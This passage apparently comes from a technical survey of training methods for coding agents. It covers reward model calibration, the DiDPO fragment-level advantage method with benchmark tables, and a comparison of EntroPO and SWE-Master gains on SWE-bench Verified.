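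Being good at picking the best of several attempts is not enough to show that a reward model is safe to train on. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at this, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. RL training was steady with one and collapsed with the other. The model that caused the collapse was worse calibrated and often gave high scores to failed trajectories. With a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the trajectories that score 0.9 are correct. Calibration matters more in RL because every score affects the update, whereas picking the best attempt only requires a correct trajectory to score highest.

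### DiDPO: credit for parts of an edit

*DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents "diff-in-diff policy optimisation" as an extension of GRPO that gives more precise credit to code changes. A diff is the set of changes between two versions of a program. Despite its name, DiDPO is an RL method and doesn't use preference pairs.

One edit can change several things at once, and whole edits rarely match between attempts. DiDPO therefore looks for similar fragments of edits across attempts at the same task. It favours fragments that are long enough to be meaningful and appear in several attempts. Each token's advantage is then

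$$\hat A = A^E + \lambda A^D$$

where $A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole trajectory. $A^D$ compares the trajectory's reward with the rewards of others that contain a similar fragment, after discounting for the number of turns still to come. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1.2.

Suppose the same loop appears in four attempts, two of which pass. The extra term raises the loop's advantage in the passing attempts and lowers it in the failing ones. If all four attempts pass after the same number of further turns, the extra term is zero. DiDPO therefore widens the difference in advantage between attempts that share code, but it doesn't directly reward a fragment for appearing only in successful attempts.

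The table shows average percentage scores on APPS, HumanEval, MBPP, LiveCodeBench and LeetCode problems. All the RL runs started from the SFT model. GiGPO is an RL method that compares actions taken from identical states of the program.

| Model | SFT | GRPO | GiGPO | DiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 53.7 | 58.6 |

DiDPO beat GRPO by 5.6 and 8.0 points and added only about 2.3% to training time. When Wang and colleagues compared whole edits instead of fragments, the 7-billion-parameter model's APPS score fell from 31.3% to 25.0%, close to GRPO's 23.8%. The agents edited programs over several turns, but the tasks were short functions and contest problems. The method has not yet been shown to work on repositories, where trajectories are longer and attempts may have less code in common.

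### Comparing the gains

EntroPO and SWE-Master both report single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after the stage that follows SFT.

| Method | Model | After SFT | After DPO, KTO or RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntroPO, DPO form | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 49.8 | 6.0 |
| EntroPO, KTO form | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 43.8 | 51.6 | 7.8 |
| SWE-Master, RL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8 | 61.4 | 3.6 |
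| EntroPO, KTO form | Qwen3-4B | 2.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Master, RL | Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 33.4 | 5.8 |

EntroPO has the larger gain on the bigger models and SWE-Master on the smaller one. These gains don't clearly show which approach is better, because the two projects used different training tasks, context limits and SFT data. SWE-Master's larger model also started 14 points higher, which left it fewer easy issues to solve.

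Yu and colleagues suggest that offline preference learning can be more effective than online RL. Their best EntroPO run with 16 attempts scored 60.4%, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, Together AI's RL-trained agent, which also chose from several attempts. But the two systems use different base models, tools and methods of choosing among attempts. EntroPO's result may also partly reflect RL, because according to Shum and colleagues, its base model, Qwen3-Coder, had already been trained with RL using feedback from running code.

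The Qwen3-4B rows are the most informative, because both projects started from the same version of the model and gave it tools based on the same framework, R2E-Gym. After SFT, EntroPO's model solved 2.4% of issues and SWE-Master's solved 27.6%. This gap was over four times as large as the gain from either project's later stage. SWE-Master trained on trajectories of up to 80,000 tokens, while EntroPO's limit was 18,000 and it updated the model only through LoRA. For a small model that is new to this kind of work, better SFT is likely to matter more than the choice between preference learning and RL.
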